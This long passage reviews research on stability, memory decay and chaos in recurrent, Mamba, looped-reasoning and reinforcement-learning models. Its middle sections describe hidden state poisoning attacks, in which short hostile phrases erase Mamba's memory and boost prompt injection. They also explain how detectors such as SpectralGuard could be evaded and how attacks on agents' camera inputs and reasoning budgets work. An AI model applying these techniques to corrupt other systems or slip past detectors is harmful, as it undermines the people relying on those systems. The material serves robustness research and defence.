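Affine models can do better than these results suggest. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a 280-million-parameter linear-attention model, DeltaNet, on logs of Python sessions in which five variables exchange values. The model has to predict the output of occasional print statements, which show some of the current values. When its matrices could have eigenvalues as low as −1, the model tracked the variables perfectly, even in sessions longer than those in training, with all five random seeds. A version limited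 to eigenvalues between 0 and 1 failed, as did a Transformer.

Siems and colleagues traced this ability to a single head (one of the parallel units in a layer) that consistently used an eigenvalue of −1. Restricting that head to non-negative eigenvalues made the model's predictions much worse, while restricting any other head made no difference. An eigenvalue of −1 reverses a direction without shrinking it, so the model relies on a neutral update, which can't correct errors.

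The print statements may explain why it succeeded anyway. Chung and colleagues' theorem applies to inputs that leave every possible record intact. A print statement showing that the first variable equals 3 rules out all records in which it equals anything else. An exact tracker no longer has to distinguish those records from the rest, so it can erase errors in the directions that separated them. This is an inference that neither group tested.

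Revealed information can also harm an affine model through contraction. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability one half, and the model's input doesn't show whether it did. The model has to store a probability for each order, and after the possible swap these are (½, ½). If a print statement then shows the original order, the correct probabilities are (1, 0), but computing them from (½, ½) requires dividing by the probability of what was printed. A natural linear update can delete the impossible order but can't do this division, so it leaves (½, 0). Each further round halves the remaining number, which is below one millionth after 20 rounds. Siems and colleagues show that input sequences of this kind exist and that they make the stored state shrink exponentially. A nonlinear network can restore the state's size at every step.

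### Text that erases a memory

Language models can lose memory in the same way. Each token that Mamba reads controls how much its state decays, and Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) show in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that a short phrase can exploit this. If every token in the phrase multiplies the old state by at most ρ, then at most ρ^L of that state remains after L tokens. If the last token also writes a large new value, that value can dominate what is left of the old state.

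The mechanism was first confirmed in Mamba's first layer. A simple search chose six tokens one at a time, trying 1,000 random candidates for each. The best sequence it found left the layer in almost the same state whether or not a document came before it, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

To test whether this affects answers, Le Mercier and colleagues gave models the abstract of a scientific paper, then a hostile phrase, then six other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first. Without the phrase, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters answered about 62 percent correctly. Across seven phrases that people had written without access to the model's weights, its accuracy averaged about 55 percent, not far above guessing. Five of the seven caused a statistically significant drop. In a related test, a phrase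 of the same form but with harmless content did nearly as much damage as the hostile version, so the phrases don't work only by asking the model to forget.

SmolLM3, a Transformer of similar size, answered almost perfectly with and without the phrases. But it is also a much more capable model with extra training to follow instructions, and Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no comparable Mamba model with such training. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effects of architecture and training.

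Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid built mostly from Mamba layers, also resisted the seven phrases, perhaps because its attention layers can look back at the original text. One optimised phrase reduced it to guessing, but that phrase contained a special end-of-text marker and had the same effect on a pure Transformer, so it probably doesn't work only through the recurrent state. Jamba was more clearly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document are used to take over the model. Placing similar phrases before the instructions raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama Transformer, the score rose less, from 0.40 to 0.51, and for a 70-billion-parameter one it fell.

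Overwriting the first layer is not enough to do harm. An optimiser produced phrases that overwrote it more completely than the hand-written phrases did, yet most did less damage. Among the hand-written phrases, the best indicator of damage was the size of the output from the 29th of the model's 64 blocks, which had a correlation of −0.97 with the score. Optimising directly for that output produced a more effective attack.

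### Why strong forgetting looks like order

If two copies of Mamba read different documents and then the same hostile phrase, their states converge within a few tokens. Measured by the Lyapunov exponent, the model is extremely stable, but it has lost the information it needs to answer questions about the documents. The contraction bound does not reveal this loss either, because it limits how far an input change can move the state without measuring how much of the earlier input the state retains.

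The attack would also barely change an exponent averaged over a long text. Suppose a component of the state keeps 99.99 percent of its value at each token, so its exponent is −0.0001 per token and 37 percent of the value remains after 10,000 tokens. If the component instead keeps only 30 percent at each of ten of those tokens, about two millionths of the original value remains at the end. The exponent over the whole text is then −0.0013, still very close to zero.

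*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) proposes monitoring the decay at every token by tracking the spectral radius, the size of the decay matrix's largest eigenvalue. In Mamba this matrix is diagonal, so the spectral radius is the decay factor of the component that fades most slowly. If it stays at 0.98, up to 1 percent of an old value can remain after about 228 tokens. At 0.32, less than 1 percent remains after five. Bonetto's attack used the model's gradients to lower the average spectral radius from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy on a recall task fell from 72 to 20 percent.

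Bonetto also tested whether a low spectral radius causes memory loss by capping the radius without changing the weights. A cap of 0.99 in all layers reduced accuracy from 100 percent to zero, and the same cap in a single layer reduced it to 2 percent. A cap of 0.5 in all layers also gave zero, although the milder cap should have had a much smaller effect. The intervention may have disrupted the model in some other way, so the result is weak evidence of causation.

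### How well the spectral radius detects attacks

The spectral radius of one layer is a poor detector of attacked texts. In Mamba models of three sizes, its average for attacked texts was within 0.001 of its average for normal ones. The attacked texts had the lower average in the largest model and the higher average in the other two. The detector wrongly flagged between 67 and 72 percent of normal texts. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were between 0.59 and 0.65. Half the texts were attacks, so a detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.67.

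Bonetto's main detector uses statistics from all 24 layers of the smallest model and does much better. It caught 245 of 250 attacks and raised 15 false alarms on 250 normal texts, for an F1 of 0.96. The F1 fell to 0.84 against an attacker who knew about the detector and imitated the statistics of normal text. However, Bonetto describes the normal texts as Wikipedia sentences and the attacks as texts with shuffled words, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise scrambled text, whether or not the model had lost its memory.

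Its guarantee also assumes, without proof, that any attack that destroys memory must lower the spectral radius. Bonetto acknowledges that an attack might corrupt some components and leave the radius unchanged. This seems easy in principle, because the radius depends only on the slowest-fading component. With 16 components, an attacker could erase the other 15 without changing the radius. Reversing the parity units' state also destroys the record, but the size of the multiplier stays at 1 in the first unit, and the tanh unit contracts as strongly as before.

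*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes a competing detector that uses the outputs of Mamba's blocks rather than the spectral radius. It is a classifier trained to flag hostile phrases in résumés before another model reads them. It identified altered résumés with an F1 of 99.3 percent, which fell to 91.6 percent when the phrases had a different structure from those in training. That drop matters in practice because attackers can invent new kinds of phrase.

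### Noise, longer sequences and hostile inputs

These experiments can't substitute for each other. Injecting noise disturbs the hidden state while the inputs stay the same, so it shows whether a model corrects errors in its state, but not whether a realistic input could cause them.

A longer sequence gives the model's own small errors more time to accumulate but adds no disturbance, and the model can also fail for unrelated reasons. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained Transformers that apply the same block once per swap to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. With 11 to 19 swaps, the models got all five balls right 90.6 percent of the time. With 20 to 40 swaps, this fell to 4.6 percent, or 35.1 percent for a larger model. Adding a standard code for each token's absolute position reduced accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from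 90.6 to 18.0 percent, probably because the longer sequences contained unfamiliar position codes rather than because the models gradually lost track of the balls.

Anand and Pappas trained simplified linear forecasters that read different lengths of past data, and found that an attacker could cause larger errors when the forecaster read more. Their theory predicts that these errors grow exponentially with length if the part that reads the data is unstable. But in these forecasters the first stage of that part was stable, with a spectral radius between 0.87 and 0.93. Errors that increase with length are therefore not enough to show that the part that reads the data is unstable.

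Hostile inputs test how much harm an attacker can do, and the result depends heavily on how well the attacker searches. On a series of daily births in the United States, a gradient-based attack raised the average error of Anand and Pappas's full forecaster only from 379.1 to 379.5. An attack that rescaled the input without using the model raised the error to 922.4 while staying below the same alarm threshold. For text, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) pairs each hostile token with a random one at the same position to separate the harm done by the attacker's choice from the harm done by any replacement.

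In state tracking, replacing a token usually changes the correct answer, so a fair attack must keep it the same, for example by inserting moves that cancel out, such as swapping the same two objects twice. In an affine model, the choice of moves could matter a great deal. If the first parity unit picks up an error of 0.01 at every step, random bits keep reversing the accumulated error, which typically takes about 10,000 steps to reach a size of 1. If the input is a one followed only by zeros, the errors all add up in the same direction and reach 1 in 100 steps. Chung and colleagues drew their test inputs at random, so the lengths they report may be far longer than a model could handle if an attacker chose the inputs.

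## Does chaos in the loop between agent and environment predict an agent's failures?

When a control agent makes a small error, its action moves the robot or the game slightly differently, which changes its next observation. The conditional Lyapunov exponent omits this feedback because it compares two copies of the network that receive the same inputs. To include the feedback, we have to track the environment's state and the agent's hidden state together. The exponent of this closed loop can have the opposite sign to the conditional exponent.

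### Two stable parts and an unstable loop

Let x be the state of an environment, which the agent observes, and let h be the agent's memory, which is also its action:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + h(t)

h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) − k x(t).

Without the agent, a disturbance to x shrinks by 10 percent per step. If two copies of the agent receive the same observations, the difference between their values of h halves at each step. The environment and the agent are therefore each stable on their own for any k, the strength of the agent's response to its observations.

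Once the agent and environment are connected, each step multiplies a disturbance by the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (−k, 0.5). For k above 0.04, its eigenvalues are a complex pair of size √(0.45 + k), so the loop's Lyapunov exponent is ½ ln(0.45 + k). This is positive when k exceeds 0.55.

| Environment's own factor | k | Exponent of hidden state | Exponent of environment | Exponent of loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
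| 0.9 | 0.19 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | −0.69 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.26 | −0.69 | +0.10 | −0.11 |

With k = 0.76, the agent pushes x back toward zero too hard and too late, so x overshoots by more each time. With an environment factor of 1.1, x would grow without bound on its own, but the agent stabilises it. The hidden state's exponent is the same in all three cases, so it can't predict which loop is stable.

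The small-gain theorem guarantees stability when the product of the agent's and environment's gains is below 1. The environment's gain is 10 and the agent's is 2k, so the theorem guarantees stability only for k below 0.05, an eleventh of the true limit.

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, found the same kind of instability in training. They trained 100-unit tanh networks to bring a sliding mass to rest at a target, given its position but not its velocity. The networks first learned to push the mass back toward the target, which made it swing back and forth more and more widely.

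A linear version of the network shows why the swings grow. At this stage the eigenvalues of the loop are 1 ± √σ, where σ is the overlap between the input and output weights. Pushing against the position makes σ negative, so both eigenvalues have size √(1 + |σ|), which is always above 1. At σ = −0.1, the swings grow by about 5 percent per step. Training then stalled until the network learned to infer the velocity and the loop became stable. The networks had started at g = 0.1, deep in the ordered phase, so their coupling strength did not predict the instability.

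Testing a network on fixed inputs can miss such failures. Ger and Barak also trained a network to copy a successful controller's outputs on random inputs. Partway through training, its performance in the loop dropped sharply, with no similar rise in its copying error.

### Chaos in simulated robots

Young and Pugeault were, to their knowledge, the first to estimate the full set of Lyapunov exponents for trained agents in continuous control. In their 2024 experiments, they used three learning methods on seven simulated tasks, with three training runs for each combination, and averaged each agent's exponents over 20 starting states. Two of the methods, SAC and TD3, train feedforward policies, while the third, Dreamer V3, has a recurrent memory.

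An agent that took no action had an exponent of zero on every task, so any chaos came from how the trained agents controlled the bodies. On three simple tasks (steering a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up), SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, but Dreamer V3 had positive ones. On the four harder tasks (making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a "cheetah" run), all three methods had positive exponents. SAC and TD3 agents have no hidden state, so a loop can be chaotic without a recurrent network.

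Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative on the three simple tasks and positive on the four harder ones. So on the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's movements were chaotic but its rewards converged. For example, the pole kept moving unpredictably within a region where the reward was high.

Two copies of a walking robot can also diverge harmlessly. If a disturbance puts one copy half a stride behind the other, their joint angles will be very different, but both may be walking well. But chaos can also hurt performance. For one walker trained with SAC, changing the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees produced a visibly different run after about 50 steps and changed the total reward considerably.

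These exponents describe the physical state, which has 4 numbers for the simplest tasks and 18 for the walker and cheetah. Young and Pugeault did not measure the divergence of Dreamer V3's recurrent state, which has 4,096 numbers. A positive exponent for the physical state shows that the loop as a whole is unstable, but not whether the recurrent state amplifies disturbances or only changes in response to the body's diverging motion.

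### Penalising divergence during training

Young and Pugeault then trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on divergence. Its internal model predicted three possible futures from the same state, and the penalty was the variance among the predicted physical and hidden states. They tested the agents with Gaussian noise added to every observation.

| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Effect of penalty on reward under noise |
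|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033 | −0.028 | not reported |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | better |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | better |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | similar |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | better |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | better |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | similar |

The penalty reduced six of the seven exponents, but only one became negative. Even in Walker Stand, where the exponent fell most, a disturbance of 0.0001 would grow to 1 after about 140 steps instead of 55, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

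The changes in the exponent also don't match the gains under noise. In Walker Stand, the exponent fell a lot without a clear gain, while Cartpole Swingup improved even though its exponent rose. The penalty may therefore help for some other reason, such as making the agent prefer states whose future its model can predict confidently. In Cartpole Swingup, the agent also earned more reward without noise, 866 instead of 781. As with the penalties on classifiers' exponents, nobody tested these agents against an attacker.

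Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, reduced the exponents much further. They ran a trained agent from 128 starting states and chose the run with the highest reward as a reference. They then retrained the agent to follow that run, using the new reward

1 / ( (κd)² + 1 ).

Here d is the distance between the agent's next observation and the observation that follows the nearest point on the reference run, and κ is a constant of about 2.4. The reward falls to one half when d is about 0.42. The new reward constrains everything the agent can observe, whereas standard rewards for walking constrain only a few quantities, such as the height, angle and speed of the torso, and leave the others free to diverge.

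For a SAC agent controlling a walking humanoid, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003, and the average reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940. A tiny disturbance would grow about thirtyfold in 18 steps at the higher exponent, but takes a whole episode to grow that much at the lower one. Across the three humanoid tasks, SAC's reward rose by 9 percent on average, partly because unstable movements had been making the robot fall, so chaos did contribute to failures in these tasks.

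An agent that fails completely can also have a low exponent. Agents trained with PPO, another standard method, had an exponent of only 0.012 on the same walking task, but their average reward was just 28. A robot lying on the floor may hardly respond to small disturbances. It is therefore only useful to compare exponents between agents that can do the task.

### Divergence near obstacles

In some places, nearby trajectories should separate. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) mapped finite-time exponents for agents crossing grids with obstacles. In one grid, the average exponent in cells beside a wall rose from 0.004 before training to 0.099 after 1,200 episodes. They interpret this ridge of high values as a safety barrier that the agent has learned, and they count larger values as better.

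Agents that start in neighbouring cells may take different routes around the wall, and both routes can be safe. The exponent would be large in those cells because a small displacement changes the route, but it doesn't measure whether the new route leads to a collision.

Nasir and Zenati also used the exponent to certify a pendulum controller. The largest exponent near the upright position was 0.716 per step, so a disturbance could grow by a factor of 1.6 million over 20 steps. They could therefore guarantee a final error below 0.05 only for disturbances smaller than 0.00000003. The guarantee is weak because it assumes the largest growth found anywhere in the region. They also found a serious flaw in a lunar-landing agent, but by counting where its trajectories ended up rather than by using the exponent. The trajectories often ended in loops away from the landing pad.

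### Agents with memory in mazes and games

Only one of these studies measured the divergence of memory and environment together. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of recurrent agent, including Mamba, on small mazes and video games. In the mazes, the agent saw only the nine squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start but kept its memory, so it could learn the route.

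After several attempts, the agent settled into repeating the same route, and its hidden state traced a closed loop. Li and colleagues slightly disturbed the combined state and measured the disturbance's average growth rate over 1,000 steps. These exponents were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for untrained random networks. Training thus seems to have removed chaos from these loops, whereas the trained robot controllers of Young and Pugeault introduced it. Repeated episodes in a fixed maze give the agent a regular sequence of observations, which helps to stabilise its memory.

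The result covers only agents that had already settled. The exponent might differ during exploration, when an error could leave a wrong route in memory. The maze agent chooses among only four moves, so a tiny disturbance usually doesn't change its move. A larger one can send it down another corridor.

Li and colleagues also added larger random disturbances to the hidden state. Most agents soon returned to their usual loop, but those playing Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving enemies or prey, took much longer. Li and colleagues did not search for harmful changes to the observations, so the agents' resistance to attack is unknown.

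### When the return becomes a fractal

Chaos in the loop can also make an agent harder to train. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards or costs, usually with later ones counting less:

J(θ) = Σ γ^t c(t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, ….

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, c(t) is the cost at step t, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, proved that J can stop being a smooth function of θ when

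λ > −ln γ,

where λ is the exponent of the closed loop.

To see why, change θ by a small amount δ. The two trajectories separate roughly as δe^(λt), while the discount shrinks the effect on the return by γ^t. If the separation grows faster than the discount shrinks it, later steps matter more and more, until the trajectories are as far apart as they can get. Ignoring constants, this happens at step ln(1/δ)/λ. The discount at that step is

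δ^α, with α = −ln γ/λ,

so the return can change by about this fraction of its range. When α is below 1, the ratio of this change to δ becomes infinite as δ goes to zero. The return then has no slope for gradient descent to follow, and its graph can be a fractal, with new irregularities at every scale.

For γ = 0.99, the critical exponent is 0.010. With an exponent of 0.1, α is about 0.1, so changing a parameter by one ten-billionth could change the return by about a tenth of its range. The exponents of all the unpenalised Dreamer V3 agents in the table would be above 0.010, and that of the retrained SAC humanoid would be below it.

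The theorem limits how rough the return can be, but the return may be smoother than that limit. If the reward is the same in every state, the return is constant however chaotic the loop is. Wang and colleagues note that if the dynamics are smooth, the return over a finite number of steps is smooth too, although its slopes may be enormous. In experiments at γ = 0.9, they estimated an α of about 0.43 for Acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, while the return for an ordinary pendulum looked smooth.

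Sensitivity to parameters differs from sensitivity to observations. Training changes the policy's parameters, which stay fixed in use, whereas an attacker changes the observations the policy receives. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for changes to the starting state. This is closer to an attack, but it still concerns one disturbance of the environment. Neither condition includes how strongly the policy responds to a changed camera image. Discounting can also hide a failure that matters in practice, since at γ = 0.99 a fall at step 500 has less than 1 percent of the weight of a fall at the start.

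### Attacks on agents with recurrent memory

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents similar to Dreamer on 20 simulated tasks by attacking their camera images. Half the tasks involved a robot arm, and the others included walking, balancing and reaching. The attacker knew the agent's weights and could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Each agent's score was its average performance over a range of attack sizes, with a maximum of 1.

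They compared attacks at different times on four of the tasks. For two of the agents, the average scores over five kinds of attack were:

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE | R2-Dreamer with random noise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| First half of episode | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second half of episode | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
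| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Early attacks did more harm than late ones, although both affected the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors persist in the recurrent memory after the attack stops. This is plausible, but an attack can also have lasting effects on the robot's physical state. If an early attack makes a walker fall, the walker will lose reward later even if its memory recovers at once. A late attack begins when the robot is probably already standing or has reached its target.

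The carry-over also seems limited. If R2-Dreamer scores about 0.96 without any attack, attacking all frames lowers its score by 0.44. Attacking only the first half lowers it by 0.25 and attacking only the second half lowers it by 0.18, which together are about the same loss.

Recovery from intermittent attacks often seems to be quick. Attacking every fourth frame instead of every second halves the number of attacked frames, but cuts R2-Dreamer's loss from about 0.22 to 0.03. Three clean frames in a row usually seem enough to correct most of the harm. That would be surprising if small errors generally grew into failures. It doesn't rule out chaos, though, because the robot's movements could still diverge without affecting its reward.

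*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) criticises an earlier half-episode test on world-model agents because it had no matched, non-adversarial controls. Random noise of the same size is not an adequate control, because it causes much smaller errors in the agent's actions. The paper studies robots that follow written instructions and uses controls matched for the size of the action errors and how long those errors keep the same direction.

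Zhang and colleagues also compared attacks with different aims. Two tried to change the policy's choice of action or make it more random, and one tried to lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. The other two targeted the memory, either by moving it as far as possible from its undisturbed state or by making it disagree with the agent's own prediction. R2-Dreamer's scores on all tasks, with every frame attacked, were:

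| Target of attack | Robot-arm tasks | Other control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: change the action | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Policy: make it more random | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Estimated future reward | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Memory: move the state | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Memory: disagree with prediction | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Attacks on memory were far more harmful than noise, but they were the most harmful attack in only 8 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Attacks on the policy were the most harmful in 40, and attacks on the estimated reward in 32.

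All five attacks work through the memory, because the policy chooses its action from the memory alone, but they push the memory in different directions. Moving it as far as possible did less harm than moving it in a direction that affects the policy or the estimated reward. An exponent measures how far the state moves, so it would not capture this difference.

### The missing experiment

Zhang and colleagues explain their results with a product of Jacobians like the one used to compute the Lyapunov exponent, but they did not calculate these Jacobians or any exponents, and their formula leaves out the feedback through the environment. Young and Pugeault measured exponents but did not run adversarial attacks. The two studies share five tasks, including Walker Walk and Cartpole Balance, but their results can't be combined because they used different agents, and Zhang and colleagues' agents acted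 from images.

A direct test would need many recurrent agents that perform the same task equally well, because differences in task or basic ability could produce a misleading correlation. For each agent, researchers would measure the conditional exponent of the memory, the exponent of the whole loop, and the reward lost to the strongest attack they could find. Resetting the memory when an attack stops, while leaving the robot where it is, would show how much of the later loss comes from memory.

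The exponents should also be compared with a simpler predictor, which is how much a small change in one observation can alter the agent's next action. If the simpler predictor ranked the agents just as well, measuring chaos would add nothing to the prediction.

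## Are looped reasoning models and text-generating agents chaotic?

Some AI systems compute for many steps before they answer or act. A looped model repeatedly applies the same block to a latent state, and a language model generates text that becomes part of its input. In both cases, a small disturbance could grow before the system answers or acts.

### How a looped model reaches an answer

For a fixed puzzle x, a looped model updates its latent state z by

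z(t+1) = F(z(t), x).

If training has worked, the state approaches a fixed point, a state that F leaves unchanged, and a decoder turns this state into the solution. The model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) loops until the state practically stops changing, so harder puzzles take more loops.

A model that has settled at a stable fixed point isn't chaotic, because small disturbances of its state die out. But before it settles, nearby states can separate exponentially for a while, which physicists call transient chaos.

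### Mapping the time to an answer

In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for transient chaos in four architectures: Equilibrium Reasoners on Sudoku, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model on mazes, the Tiny Recursive Model on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and Parcae, a looped language model that they fine-tuned on an arithmetic task called Countdown.

These models usually start from an arbitrary latent state, such as a random vector. Lai and colleagues kept the weights and the puzzle fixed and varied only this starting state across a two-dimensional slice of the latent space. For each of 40,000 starting states in a slice, they counted how many loops the model ran before the decoded answer stopped changing.

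On hard puzzles, the resulting maps looked like fractals, with fast and slow starting states interleaved at finer and finer scales. To measure this, Lai and colleagues divided each map into small boxes and calculated

−Σ p_i ln p_i

for each box, where p_i is the share of starting states that took i loops. The average over all boxes is the basin entropy. A box in which every state takes 12 loops contributes zero, and a box in which half take 12 and half take 20 contributes 0.69.

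Basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of loops a puzzle required. Some correlation is expected, because longer runs leave room for more different settling times. But a second measure, which is less open to this objection, gave similar results. It uses the share f(ε) of starting states at distance ε from each other whose settling times differ, which follows

f(ε) ∝ ε^α.

If the boundaries between fast and slow regions are smooth, α is 1, so moving two starting states ten times closer together makes them ten times less likely to have different settling times. If α is 0.1, the same move makes them only about 20 percent less likely to differ.

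In some models, the maps became simpler under magnification, so a small enough change to the starting state would usually not affect the settling time.

### Nearly correct answers as saddle points

The slow trajectories lingered near saddle points, which are states that attract trajectories along some directions and repel them along others. Lai and colleagues decoded these states and found answers that were almost right. The maze answers were routes into dead ends, and the Sudoku answers were grids with a repeated digit.

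A rule for turning an angle shows how such a state can delay an answer without changing it:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.2 sin θ(t).

The angle settles at π, where small disturbances shrink by 20 percent per step. It can also stay at zero, but small disturbances there grow by 20 percent per step. Zero represents the nearly correct answer, and how long the angle takes to get within 0.1 of π depends on how close to zero it starts.

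| Starting angle | Steps to get within 0.1 of π |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 43 |
| 0.0001 | 68 |
| 0.000001 | 94 |

A starting angle of −0.01 also takes 43 steps, but goes round the circle the other way. Copies that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are on opposite sides of the circle after about 29 steps, then meet at π. Comparing them midway would make the system look unstable, even though both copies reach the same answer.

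A single saddle is not enough to cause chaos. In a large latent space with many saddles, the side on which a trajectory leaves one saddle can determine which saddle it reaches next. Repeated splits can produce a fractal map.

Lai and colleagues also recorded the largest distance reached at any point between the decoded answers from neighbouring starting states. Across puzzles, this distance correlated strongly with how often the model switched between candidate answers before settling.

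Their statistics are weaker evidence of how reliable the final answers are, because they kept only slices in which at least 90 percent of the starting states reached the model's final answer. This selection partly explains the agreement among answers.

### Learning to leave a wrong answer

Lai and colleagues followed a small looped Transformer through training to see where the saddles come from. Its task was to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, modulo 3. Each unknown can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 6,561 candidate solutions.

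For about the first 150,000 training steps, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers. All its finite-time Lyapunov exponents were negative, and its state moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point and stayed there. Then the wrong answers abruptly became unstable saddles. The model began to reach the right answer, and its basin entropy jumped at the same time.

After this change, some exponents were positive. Lai and colleagues divided the unknowns into those solvable by direct substitution and those that need several steps of elimination. Only the second group had positive exponents.

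This reverses the pattern in earlier experiments, where training usually made chaotic networks more stable. A model can be very stable because it settles at once on a wrong answer, and it needs some instability around wrong answers to be able to abandon them. The experiment covers only one small model and doesn't show how much instability is necessary, but it does show that negative exponents can't be taken as a sign that a looped reasoner works.

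Settling can also be slow for reasons other than transient chaos. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied looped models close to their solutions, where disturbances shrink but may shrink slowly. In the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, one component of the state flipped back and forth around the solution. If such a component shrinks by 1 percent at each loop, it takes 687 loops to become a thousand times smaller.

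Park and Rusch removed this component once, near the solution, and let the model continue. It settled sooner and gave the same answer. When they suppressed the flipping earlier, before the answer had stabilised, performance got worse, so the flipping seems to help at first. Lai and colleagues stopped counting when the decoded answer stopped changing, so most of this later delay would not appear in their maps. The delay does make a model run longer if it waits for the state itself to settle.

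### Changing the puzzle instead of the starting state

Lai and colleagues varied the starting latent state, but an attacker normally controls the problem text instead. Changing the text has a different effect from changing the starting state. A model with a single stable fixed point ends up there wherever it starts, but many looped models receive the problem again at every loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes that this makes the fixed point depend on the input.

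We can calculate how strongly. If a small change δx to the input moves the fixed point by δz, both sides of z = F(z, x) must change by the same amount, which gives

δz = (I − J)⁻¹ B δx,

where J and B are the derivatives of F with respect to the state and the input. With one state variable and J just below 1, the fixed point can move much farther than the input does, as the state of the stable one-unit network did under a lasting input change.

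As in state tracking, a fair attack must leave the correct answer unchanged, for example by adding a Sudoku clue that the other clues already imply.

Attackers can also target the time a model takes to answer. Lai and colleagues cite attacks on models that reason in written text, in which a chosen prompt made the model use ten times as much computation as a nearly identical harmless one. Under such an attack, an agent with a fixed computing budget might have to act before it finished reasoning, even if more time would have led it to the right answer.

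### Fixed points and cycles in looped language models

Looped language models usually have more stable latent states than these puzzle solvers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the latent states of four such models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems. The states settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model, but kept drifting in Ouro.

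Each loop in these models passes through several different layers, so the state keeps changing from layer to layer even after the model has settled. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the state follows the same path on every loop, which Blayney and colleagues call a "cyclic" trajectory. True orbits, in which the state differs from one loop to the next and later returns to an earlier value, are much rarer. In Huginn, only about 0.02 percent of tokens failed to settle, or 0.14 percent after a long system prompt describing the model's character. These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye.

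They also tested whether stability helps a model run for more loops than it did in training. They trained 140-million-parameter Parcae models with different values of ρ, a number that multiplies the state between loops. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the model's predictions stayed about equally good when it ran for more loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the trained range.

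Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tried to stabilise Ouro, which developers had trained with four loops. Their method penalises an estimate of the size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue and varies the number of loops during training. The average accuracies on five mathematics tests were:

| Version of Ouro | 4 loops | 8 loops |
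|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning for stability | 74.2% | 65.6% |

The stabilised model still lost almost nine points when it ran for twice as long. Stability also did not guarantee correct answers. In small models that Yang and colleagues trained to add numbers, one placement of the normalisation layers kept the state bounded, but the state settled where the answers were wrong.

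Ouro's drift is not evidence of chaos either, because a state can leave the region where its decoder works while nearby states drift along with it. Detecting chaos would require tracking pairs of nearby states. The accuracy figures also don't measure robustness to input changes, since they come from running the same questions for longer rather than changing them.

### How generated texts diverge

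A text-generating model forms a loop because the text it has already written becomes part of its input. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied this loop in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They added tiny random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt and compared the resulting texts. The model always chose the most probable token, so token selection added no randomness.

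In about 90 percent of pairs, both copies wrote the same words at first. The difference between their hidden states stayed small and could shrink, giving a negative finite-time exponent. Eventually, the two most probable tokens were so close in probability that the disturbance reversed their order. One copy then wrote a different token and took it as input, and the difference between the hidden states suddenly grew.

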